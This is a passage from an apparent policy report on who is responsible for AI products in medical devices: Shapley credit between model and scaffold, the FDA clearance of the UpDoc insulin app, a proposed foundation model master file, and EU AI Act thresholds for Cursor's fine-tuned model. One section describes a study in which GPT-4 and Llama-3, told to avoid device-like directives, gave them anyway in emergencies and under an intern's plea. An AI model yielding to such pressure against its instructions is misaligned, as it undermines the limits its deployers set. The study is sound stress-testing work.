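| | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 25 |
| Strong model | 20 | 60 |

The finished product, the strong model in the scaffold, scores 60, which is 50 points more than the weak model alone. Adding the strong model first raises the score from 10 to 20, so the model gets 10 points of credit and the scaffold gets 40. Adding the scaffold first raises the score from 10 to 25, and the strong model then raises it to 60, so the model gets 35 points and the scaffold gets 15. Both calculations are correct. If credit brought legal duties with it, the laboratory would argue for the first order and the software company for the second.

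The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts can be added. The model gets (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5 and the scaffold gets (40 + 15) / 2 = 27.5. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal credit, a contributor that never changes the result gets nothing, and a contributor's shares from separate problems add up when the problems are combined.

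Researchers already use Shapley values to study agents. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies them to modules such as planning and reflection. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculates exact values for five scaffold components by testing all 32 combinations. In its tests, the interference between components reversed between a model with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion.

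In the invented example, the strong model adds 10 points on its own and the scaffold adds 15, but together they add 50. The other 25 points appear only when both are present. The Shapley value splits them equally between the two, which is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that an equal split is correct.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is no model at all, the product scores 0 with or without the scaffold. The strong model's credit is then 20 or 60, which averages 40, and the scaffold's is 0 or 40, which averages 20. This makes the model the product's primary layer, whereas the scaffold got more credit when the baseline was the weak model. The variance method, applied to the four scores in the table, splits the credit differently again, with 36% going to the model, 53% to the scaffold and 11% to the interaction.

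### What a regulator could do with such measurements

These experiments are better at locating a fault than at ranking companies. Wang, Zhao and Ding also built a small scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. When they removed the part that summarises earlier steps, one model's history overflowed in 67 of 72 browser attempts, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. If the clinic's triage assistant started to mishandle messages about chest pain after an update, the software company could rerun those messages with the previous scaffold and then with the previous model to learn which change to reverse. A regulator could reasonably demand this test after an incident.

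A regulator could also require tests of the finished product, since the same model may score very differently in someone else's scaffold. These tests would need many tasks to detect differences between scaffolds reliably. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points between two scaffolds only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

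Choosing the responsible company this way would be a mistake. The triage assistant sorts symptoms, searches guidelines and books appointments, and the primary layer could be different for each task. The answer could also change quickly. About a week after Kapoor's group published the 42% score for Opus 4.5, the new scaffold and corrections to the grading had raised it to 95%. A designation letter on the FDA's 60-day timetable would have arrived long after its evidence was out of date. A scaffold that raises ability may also do little for safety. Starace cites a large comparison by Gringras in which the scaffold had little effect on safety scores when the question format stayed the same.

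Most of these experiments also don't measure the fine-tuner's contribution, although further training can improve a model considerably, as it did for the coding company Cursor. Adding the clinic's data firm to the Shapley calculation would mean three contributions and six possible orders, and someone would have to repeat the nurse-call fine-tune on a weaker model that nobody intended to sell. Liu and Han also cite experiments in which models fine-tuned on records of work in one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. The size of the data firm's contribution could therefore depend on a scaffold that the software company wrote and might later change.

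## An insulin app with a language model: software as a medical device

Medical device regulators look at what a company says its software is for, not at which layer of the product contributes most. If the purpose is medical, the software is a device, and the company that gave it that purpose is the manufacturer and is responsible for everything in it. UpDoc, an app that tells people with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, went through the regulatory process for medical devices in 2025. A general chatbot can answer many of the same questions without going through that process, provided its maker does not offer it as a medical product.

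### Purpose, seriousness and four categories

The term "software as a medical device" comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators. The IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) defines it as software that serves a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, without being part of a physical device. A phone app that calculates insulin doses fits the definition, but the code that drives an insulin pump does not, because the pump cannot work without it.

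Whether a purpose is medical depends on the maker's "objective intent", which regulators read from the specifications, instructions and other information the maker supplies. A spreadsheet is not a medical device even if a nurse uses it to work out doses, but it would become one if a company filled in the formulas and sold it as an insulin calculator.

The IMDRF sorts software as a medical device into four categories, with IV the highest, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to the healthcare decision.

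| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software counts as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It counts as driving care if it guides the next test or treatment, or triages patients. It counts as informing care if it sets out options or gathers information and nobody needs to act immediately. A condition is critical if fast, accurate action can prevent death or lasting disability. It is serious if accuracy matters but there is normally time to catch a mistake, and non-serious if it progresses slowly and predictably.

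Software that reads brain scans of stroke patients to guide emergency treatment is in category IV. The IMDRF puts an insulin calculator for diabetic patients in category II, because it aids the treatment of a serious condition that is not normally an emergency. But the IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional support, which would move the calculator to category III even if it worked the same way.

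The clinic's triage assistant would be in category III. Triage counts as driving care, and software that covers several conditions takes the category of the most serious one, here something like a heart attack. If the software company instead described the product as a way to look up health leaflets, it would only inform care and drop to category II.

The category depends on the maker's description of the use, not on the technology, so a lookup table and a language model described for the same use belong in the same category. The IMDRF left risks that come from the technology to the maker's own risk management. Its follow-up document (IMDRF, 2025) covers hazards that arise from a product's design as well as its intended use.

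The grid is a shared vocabulary and has no legal force. The FDA's Class II is unrelated to the IMDRF's category II.

### Bought-in software

The IMDRF notes that medical software often depends on off-the-shelf software and on data from other systems. An insulin app, for example, may run on a phone's operating system and a rented server, and use dozens of free code libraries. The firms that supply these do not become device manufacturers when a patient installs the app, because they never gave their software a medical purpose. The same is true of a firm that rents a general-purpose language model to the app maker.

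The app's maker, UpDoc, is responsible for the whole device. The FDA's (2025) clearance letter requires UpDoc to register, list its device, label it truthfully, report injuries, correct faults and keep records. UpDoc must also review and approve every design change, including those too small to need the FDA's permission. The letter makes no exception for parts that UpDoc bought. If a rented language model records the wrong blood glucose reading, that is a fault in UpDoc's device, and UpDoc can demand help from the model's supplier only as far as their contract allows.

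### The clearance of UpDoc

UpDoc, Inc., a small company in Mountain View, California, filed a 510(k) on 29 September 2025. In a 510(k), a company argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA agreed 85 days later, on 23 December. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the predicate was the d-Nav System, another insulin app. UpDoc received the product code NDC, for drug dose calculators, which falls under a regulation about predicting lung function. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), an entry in its public database, also records that UpDoc is not a combination product, although its purpose is to tell people how to take a drug.

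The product has a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients and a cloud application. The cloud application contains a Conversation Service, which UpDoc also calls its Agent, and a Clinical Service. A clinician uses the portal to choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chatting or speaking. The software then calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, it cannot change a dose by more than 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

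The law firm Steptoe says that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, while a "deterministic" algorithm, which always gives the same dose for the same inputs, sets the dose. This separation made it much easier to compare UpDoc with d-Nav, whose patients enter their data on a keypad. Steptoe attributes the clearance to keeping the model out of the decisions, and expects each round of later applicants to give their models a slightly larger role in them.

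The model's mistakes can still cause harm even though it doesn't calculate the dose. Suppose a patient says that her glucose is 60 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, and the model records 160. The app should tell her to eat something sweet. Instead, the algorithm works correctly but counts the reading towards a higher dose, because 160 is above the usual target range of 80 to 130. The 20% limit would keep a 20-unit dose from rising above 24 units, but the patient still wouldn't be warned that her glucose is low.

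The public evidence includes no error rate for this step. The FDA entered "Not applicable" under both non-clinical performance and clinical studies in its decision summary, and UpDoc says in its own summary that it did no clinical testing. UpDoc submitted a usability study, in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks, and software documents covering requirements, testing, risk analysis and cybersecurity. The FDA held the software documents to its standard for software of "major" concern because a wrong dose could injure someone. UpDoc's confidential file may contain tests of how accurately the app records spoken readings, but neither public summary reports any.

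Neither summary mentions a language model or names a supplier. UpDoc listed its voice and chat interfaces as a key difference from d-Nav, but the only differences in the FDA's comparison table are the supported insulins and a plan for future changes. These documents don't show whether UpDoc rents its model, fine-tuned someone else's or trained its own.

According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company announced on 25 June 2026 that it had the first cleared software as a medical device with a patient-facing language model. Fifteen days earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) had said that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device using generative AI. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported much the same that autumn.

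A narrow definition might explain the conflict. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), the FDA counts a device as "GenAI-enabled" only if generative AI is integral to its output or functionality, and UpDoc's patients can type in their readings instead. If that isn't the reason, the FDA's public records failed to show what was in the product. Either way, if researchers found a dangerous flaw in a base model, nobody could use these records to find out whether UpDoc was affected.

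### The changes UpDoc may make on its own

The FDA also cleared a "predetermined change control plan", which lists changes that the company may make later without a new 510(k) if each one passes tests agreed in advance. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five, and so does UpDoc's own summary.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | Default glucose target, maximum configurable dose, which symptoms count as low blood sugar |
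| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, updated dose ranges |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, sliding scales |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin, new layouts, colours |
| Ways of entering data | Apple HealthKit, a new glucose monitor, voice commands |

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and pass all automated tests. Data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

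None of the categories covers replacing the language model, fine-tuning it again or moving to a newer version. The last one comes closest, but a new model behind the same voice interface is not a new way of entering data. UpDoc would also struggle to prove an exact match for a model that may answer the same question differently each time.

The user interface category covers more than minor changes. Translating a menu into Mandarin is a small change, but if the Agent also starts to hold conversations in Mandarin, the product's safety depends on how well the model understands Mandarin speakers. A weakness in that kind of understanding harmed the chest-pain patient in the clinic's case. The plan requires usability checks in proportion to the risk, which might catch the problem.

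UpDoc may still replace its model, but it would first have to decide whether the replacement could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, it would need a new 510(k). If not, it could approve the change itself and keep a record. UpDoc can make this decision only if it knows that its model is changing, and it may not know if a supplier updates a hosted model on its own schedule.

### Advice software and general chatbots

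Besides amending the rules on combination products, the 21st Century Cures Act took some software that advises clinicians out of the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency applies the exemption. It issued this guidance on 6 January 2026, reissued it on 29 January and still listed it as final in September. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these conditions:

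1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing or a continuous glucose monitor's readings.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not issue a specific directive.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation and so not rely mainly on the software.

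Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the professional has no time to check. The 2026 version relaxed the third condition, so the FDA will not enforce device rules against software for recommending a single option if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, the agency will not enforce those rules against software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble for a doctor to consider, but it will regulate software that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", and the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) calls the scope of the exception an open question.

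The exemption does not cover software that advises patients or their caregivers. The FDA says such software meets the definition of a device, so the clinic's triage assistant is a device. It might not be one if it instead gave a nurse a ranked list of options for non-urgent patients, with reasons she could check.

General chatbots give patients advice, but all of these tests depend on the software's intended purpose. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, says in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a general model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claim for it, but a model is likely to be one if someone develops or adapts it for medical purposes or claims it is suitable for them.

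In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether two general models, 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, could keep their output outside what the FDA regulates as a medical device when instructed to. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it must not give specific diagnoses or directives, especially in emergencies. Each model then received three requests in each of five medical fields. One asked for routine preventive advice, one concerned an emergency such as cardiac arrest, sepsis or an opioid overdose, and one came from a person who pleaded that they were "just an intern" and didn't know what to do. The team ran each request five times, giving 25 answers per model for each kind of request, then repeated the test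 with 48 examples from the FDA's earlier guidance added to the instructions.

| Request | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama-3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, basic instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

Adding the examples did not change the overall results for emergencies. The zeros for preventive care reflect only final answers. In four runs with the basic instructions, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with an apology.

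"Device-like" output can still be correct. Telling a bystander to call an ambulance and give naloxone for an opioid overdose is ordinary first aid, and a model that refused to do so would be worse. Weissman and colleagues judged all of the suggestions clinically appropriate, but their own table seems to contradict this. It lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, and aspirin is not a standard treatment for either.

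The test was small, and both models are now old. Newer ones may follow such instructions more closely. The results also do not make GPT-4 a device, because the law depends on what its maker intended, and the experiment measured what the models did. The results matter most to companies that build products on these models. If a company sells a tool for doctors and relies on a line in the prompt to keep it within the exemption, the model may not follow that line in an emergency.

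### Whether duties should follow claims

Suppose the same base model sits behind UpDoc and a general chatbot. In UpDoc, it can only record readings and pass on a dose that a fixed formula has calculated from a doctor's plan. UpDoc, a scaffold builder, owes the full set of device duties. In the chatbot, a patient can type in her last three readings and ask how much insulin to take tonight, and the model may answer. The model provider owes no device duties for that answer as long as it has made no medical claim, even though it hasn't restricted the model as UpDoc has.

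Much health-related use of language models is unregulated. Steptoe reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, and that the FDA has authorised no AI-enabled device for mental health. The *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* also reports that people increasingly use general models for health decisions, despite statements accompanying the models that advise against it.

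Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that regulators should look at function, so a model that behaves like a therapist should face medical device rules whatever its maker calls it.

Industry groups defend the claims rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to decide whether each software function meets the legal definition of a device before assessing its risk. The Chamber argues that neither the use of generative AI nor a clinical setting should settle the matter. The Chamber, whose members include both model providers and device makers, also wants the FDA to test products on their specific tasks rather than make broad judgments of "competency".

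There are good practical reasons to regulate products by their claimed use. The regulator then knows what to test. The FDA can check UpDoc's doses against a doctor's plan, but a general model has no list of tasks, and nobody could test it on every medical question. Regulating by function alone would also cover far too much, since medical encyclopaedias and search engines help people diagnose themselves too. And if model providers were responsible for any medical use, the cheapest way to comply would be to make their models refuse medical questions, including what to do for a friend who has stopped breathing.

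The rule is weak because the provider controls the claim. It can profit from millions of medical conversations while advising against them in its terms of use. The FDA has accepted part of this point. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the agency acknowledged in the paper that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive answer any less directive. However, the paper covers only products that are already devices. A disclaimer therefore does little for a regulated product but can keep a general chatbot from being regulated at all. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. The agency still has to turn them into policy.

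A medical claim can also come from the model's output. According to Steptoe, Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its bots had posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one had given an invalid licence number. It seems odd to say that a company has made no medical claim when its product tells users it is a doctor, but the company may never have written or approved that statement, and the IMDRF's definition of intent refers to information that the manufacturer provides.

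Regulators should probably keep the claims rule but read "claim" broadly. Intent is supposed to be judged objectively, so a regulator could count a laboratory's advertisements showing patients asking about symptoms, or a health feature in its chatbot, as evidence of intent, and give less weight to a disclaimer in the terms of use. This would still not cover a provider that says nothing about health but knows its users ask medical questions, and device law may be the wrong tool there. Weissman and colleagues suggest a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support, though they admit that nobody yet knows how to assess the safety of such broad tools.

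The MHRA's wording also covers the fine-tuner, a party that the contrast between UpDoc and a chatbot leaves out. The data firm's nurse-call fine-tune adapted the laboratory's model for a medical purpose, whether or not the firm advertised it. Under the British approach, the data firm's model and the software company's assistant could both be medical devices, each with its own manufacturer, while the laboratory's base model would remain an ordinary component.

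## The supplier behind the device: the FDA's 2026 idea of a foundation model master file

A device maker that is responsible for a rented base model can't inspect it the way a stent maker can test the steel it buys. It can test the model's answers, but it usually can't learn what data the supplier used, where the model has failed before or when it will change. In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on this problem and suggested one remedy, a confidential file about the model that the supplier would send to the agency.

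The supplier's decisions affect the device every day. According to the law firm Hall Render's summary, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), they may influence what the model refuses to answer, how it formats its output and which version is running. If the supplier tightened its policy on medical advice, the clinic's triage assistant might stop telling patients with chest pain to call an ambulance, even though the software company had changed nothing.

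### A request for comment

In November 2024 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, met to discuss generative AI in medical devices. In its briefing for the meeting, the FDA noted that a device may query a frequently changing model that is not itself a device. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways.

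The committee's discussions led to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026 with 26 numbered questions and a comment deadline of 19 October. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency takes no position on whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that the ideas about testing before sale fit existing processes but monitoring devices after sale may need new authority.

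Formal guidance could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI in devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but its main guidance came years later. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions, accepting the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them. Its first few clearances of devices built on other companies' models could set policy in the same way.

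### Testing the finished device

The FDA would evaluate the "final user-facing device" and "not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). A laboratory's benchmark scores therefore could not replace tests of the triage assistant. The scaffold experiments support this approach, since the same model can score very differently in two scaffolds.

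The FDA is considering tests modelled loosely on how the medical profession examines doctors. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes ten elements from which a device maker would choose according to the device's use and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope, calculating doses and working equally well for people with different dialects and levels of literacy. The maker would then check the device in more realistic conditions, perhaps by running it on past patients' data or in a live clinic with its answers hidden from staff. Only some devices would need a clinical trial that follows new patients.

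The amount of evidence required would depend on two scales: how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The first scale runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting with no human supervision. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the harm scale, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though it is still only information.

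The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales in principle, but says they don't yet give companies or reviewers a consistent way to place a device. It fears that a small difference in placement could bring a much heavier burden and lead companies to design around the boundaries. It wants the scales to guide how much evidence a maker needs, but not to determine the device's legal class or route to market. Both the Chamber and the FDA count sending too many patients to hospital as a harm. This matters for the clinic because a triage assistant can avoid missing a heart attack by sending everyone to the emergency department.

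### How a master file would work

A device master file already lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that device makers may refer to with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, compares the idea of a foundation model master file to an arrangement for drugs. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug company that buys it, but the FDA needs to know them to assess the drug. Innolitics says FDA staff suggested using the master file programme for an AI model bought from another company as early as 2024.

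In the clinic's case, a foundation model master file would work like this:

1. The laboratory, or a platform that hosts its model, sends a file to the FDA. Filing would be voluntary.
2. The file describes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its supported uses, its known failures, its health benchmark results (including results for different groups of patients) and its safety guardrails. It also sets out what the laboratory promises about notice of updates and whether audit logs are available.
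3. The software company gets the laboratory's permission and refers to the file in its own application for the triage assistant.
4. An FDA reviewer reads the file alongside the software company's tests. The company does not see the file unless the laboratory chooses to show it.
5. The FDA decides whether the assistant may go on sale.

The file would not authorise the laboratory's model for any medical use. The FDA could not sensibly clear the model from the file alone, because safety depends on each product's users, purpose and scaffold, which the file does not describe. Ten device makers could refer to one file, so the laboratory would not have to answer the same questions ten times, but each maker would still have to prove its own device safe.

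The file would also describe the model as the laboratory released it. After the data firm fine-tuned the model on nurse calls, the file's results for refusals or for different groups of patients might no longer hold. Unless the data firm filed something too, the reviewer would have a good description of the original model but not of the fine-tuned one the assistant uses.

A master file mainly helps the FDA, while the device maker remains almost as uninformed as before. Suppose the laboratory's file records that the model often misreads descriptions of chest pain in Portuguese. The reviewer would know this, but the device maker would design its filter without knowing it. The reviewer could ask for more tests in Portuguese, though the request might reveal part of the file's contents. The EU AI Act addresses this gap more directly by requiring model providers to pass information downstream.

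The file would also be useful beyond the review itself. If every application named the file for its model and someone later found a flaw in that model, the FDA could look up which devices depended on it. The public records on UpDoc don't allow this.

### When the laboratory updates the model

Suppose the software company had built the assistant without the data firm, using the laboratory's unmodified model, and obtained FDA clearance in March. In September the laboratory replaces the model with a newer version. In Question 24, the FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate changes like this by a model's supplier.

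The software company will know in advance about a change to the base model only if the laboratory tells it, so the contract matters. Hall Render advises device makers to seek terms on versions, notice of updates, audit rights and help with incidents. Without notice, the company has to find the change by testing. Innolitics proposes running the same kind of test every night and comparing the results with those from before the device went on sale.

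In a hypothetical example, the assistant caught 95% of emergencies when the FDA cleared it, and the software company now sends it 200 new test emergencies each night. The company expects about 10 misses a night and sets an alarm to go off at 17 or more, which will happen by chance roughly once every six weeks. If the update lowers the catch rate to 90%, the expected number of misses rises to 20, and the alarm has about an 80% chance of going off on the first night.

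But if only 10 of the 200 messages are in Portuguese, a drop in their catch rate from 95% to 50% would add fewer than five misses, and on most nights the alarm would not go off. To detect the drop, the company would have to score each language separately and test many more messages in Portuguese.

Once the software company finds the change, it does the retesting. The FDA suggests using the tests from before clearance as the baseline, so the company would repeat them on the updated product. It might also have to rewrite its instructions to the model, which it wrote for the old version. If the data firm were involved, it would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights. However, a duty to retest may not arise automatically. Lenz points out that under the FDA's quality rules a design change triggers new checks on a device already on sale, but a generative model's performance can drift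 without any distinct change.

The software company would also have to file a new 510(k) if the change were significant enough to need one. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options under discussion for changes range from internal documentation to FDA permission before the change takes effect. If the laboratory gave 60 days' notice before withdrawing the old version and the FDA took 85 days to review the new application, as it did with UpDoc, the assistant would have no cleared model to run on for at least 25 days.

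A change control plan approved in advance could avoid that gap, but a software company can't describe a model that the laboratory hasn't built yet. The company could instead propose the tests that any new version must pass. Innolitics' author described this to the 2024 committee as "getting your tests pre-approved". It seems the most practical answer to Question 24, though it works only if the company has thought of the right tests.

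Whether the software company can refuse the update depends on how it gets the model.

| Arrangement | Who decides when the model changes | Can the software company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that the laboratory updates in place | Laboratory | No, except by changing supplier or withdrawing the assistant |
| Hosted model with the version fixed by contract | Software company, until the laboratory retires the version | Only until then |
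| Downloaded weights | Software company | Yes, but it must find and fix faults itself |

Innolitics' *Foundation Models (LLM, LAM, LVM, LxM) and FDA Clearance* recommends models whose weights the device maker can freeze. Freezing the weights makes it easier to keep a cleared device within its clearance, but it also leaves the model's existing mistakes in place. The clinic does not control the model version in any of these arrangements, though it can stop using the assistant.

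### Objections to the file

The FDA concedes that a model developer has "limited incentive to disclose", and in Question 25 it asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical devices may be a small part of a large laboratory's sales, and preparing a file means documenting the model's failures for a government agency. Innolitics replies that a file could help a laboratory compete for medical customers. That argument may persuade a smaller laboratory more than it persuades a laboratory whose model is already in demand among device makers.

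Laboratories might also hesitate because the file would list supported uses. A laboratory that avoids device duties by making no medical claim could reasonably worry about telling a regulator that its model suits health care. Hall Render describes the file as a way for model developers to take part without becoming the sponsor of a device, but the FDA would have to promise clearly that filing does not count as a claim. The FDA could also make files more valuable by asking for more tests of devices whose model has no file. Device makers would then press their suppliers to file, though those whose suppliers refused would have to pay for the extra tests.

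Another objection is that a small software company would remain responsible for a model that it can't inspect and that a much larger company can change. The reply is that the software company chose the medical use, and only it can test the finished product for that use. Its responsibility also gives it a reason to insist on good contract terms or pick another supplier. This reply is convincing for faults that testing can find, but much weaker for an unannounced update, where the laboratory could prevent most of the trouble with an email. Companies that hold separate applications for one combination product must share safety reports, but a laboratory with only a master file would decide for itself what to promise about updates.

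A laboratory could also forbid medical use in its contract. The file would not help then, because a voluntary scheme can't make a laboratory supply anyone. A device maker that ignored the ban would risk suddenly losing the model while remaining responsible for its patients. It could instead use a supplier that accepts medical customers, or weights whose licence allows medical use, so one laboratory's ban need not keep devices off the market. But if most of the strongest laboratories banned medical use, regulated devices might run on weaker models than the general chatbots that patients already consult.

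### The comments and the FDA's next step

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That would protect the clinic, but "technology companies" could mean the software company, the laboratory that built the base model, or both.

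The Chamber's letter combines comments from model providers, device makers and health systems, so it gives little sense of where their interests differ. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, praised the discussion paper and told MedTech Dive that companies would otherwise face a patchwork of rules. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, said vendors should make sure their products continue to work well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

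A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the paper would inform future guidance. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said many companies were keeping to administrative tools that fall outside device law until the agency clarified its requirements.

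## Cursor's Composer 2: when further training makes a new provider in the EU

In American device law, a company becomes responsible for a product by selling it for a medical purpose. The EU's AI Act also considers purpose when it regulates AI systems, but it regulates general-purpose models separately. A company that further trains someone else's model can take on a model provider's duties if the training uses enough compute, which the European Commission measures in floating-point operations (FLOP). Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, far exceeded the Commission's threshold with Composer 2, a model it launched in March 2026.

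### A coding model on a borrowed base

Cursor's main product is a code editor with an AI agent that reads a programmer's files, changes them and runs commands. When Cursor launched Composer 2, it did not name the base model. Users soon found that it was Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published for download, and both companies confirmed this. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. According to Digital Applied (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote on 20 March that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model.

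The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor further trained Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights that uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. Cursor first continued the pre-training on a large body of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, which updated all the weights. In this second stage, the model worked through coding tasks in a close copy of Cursor's own software. It was rewarded for correct and concise solutions and penalized for bad habits, such as leaving items on its to-do list unfinished.

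| Test | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own score | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | Composer 2 in Cursor's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | none | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |

The size of the gain from the extra training depends on the comparison. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, the gain was 25 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored about 9 points higher than Kimi K2.5 when both ran in Cursor's scaffold, but less than one point higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. Only Composer 2 had been trained in Cursor's scaffold.

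Composer 2.5 followed in May, built on the same version of Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cursor says on its product page, *Composer*, that its own training accounts for 85% of the model's compute.

### The Commission's thresholds

The AI Act defines a model's provider as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Under one of the Act's recitals, a company can create a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, but the Act sets no test for when this happens. The European Commission proposed a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025).

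Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk.

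A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. Under this criterion, a company becomes a provider when its own training makes up more than a quarter of the finished model's total compute.

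The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger. Pre-training compute is approximately 6 × N × T, where N is the number of weights and T is the number of tokens. N is the same for the base and the modified model, so a company that continues the pre-training exceeds the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If the base was pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, the company would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, so it could reach the threshold with fewer tokens.

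If the modifier does not know the base's compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed number replaces the fraction.

| What the modifier knows about the base | Added compute that makes it a provider |
|---|---|
| Its training compute, at least as an estimate | More than one third of that figure |
| Only that it is a general-purpose model with systemic risk | More than about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Only that it is another general-purpose model | More than about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

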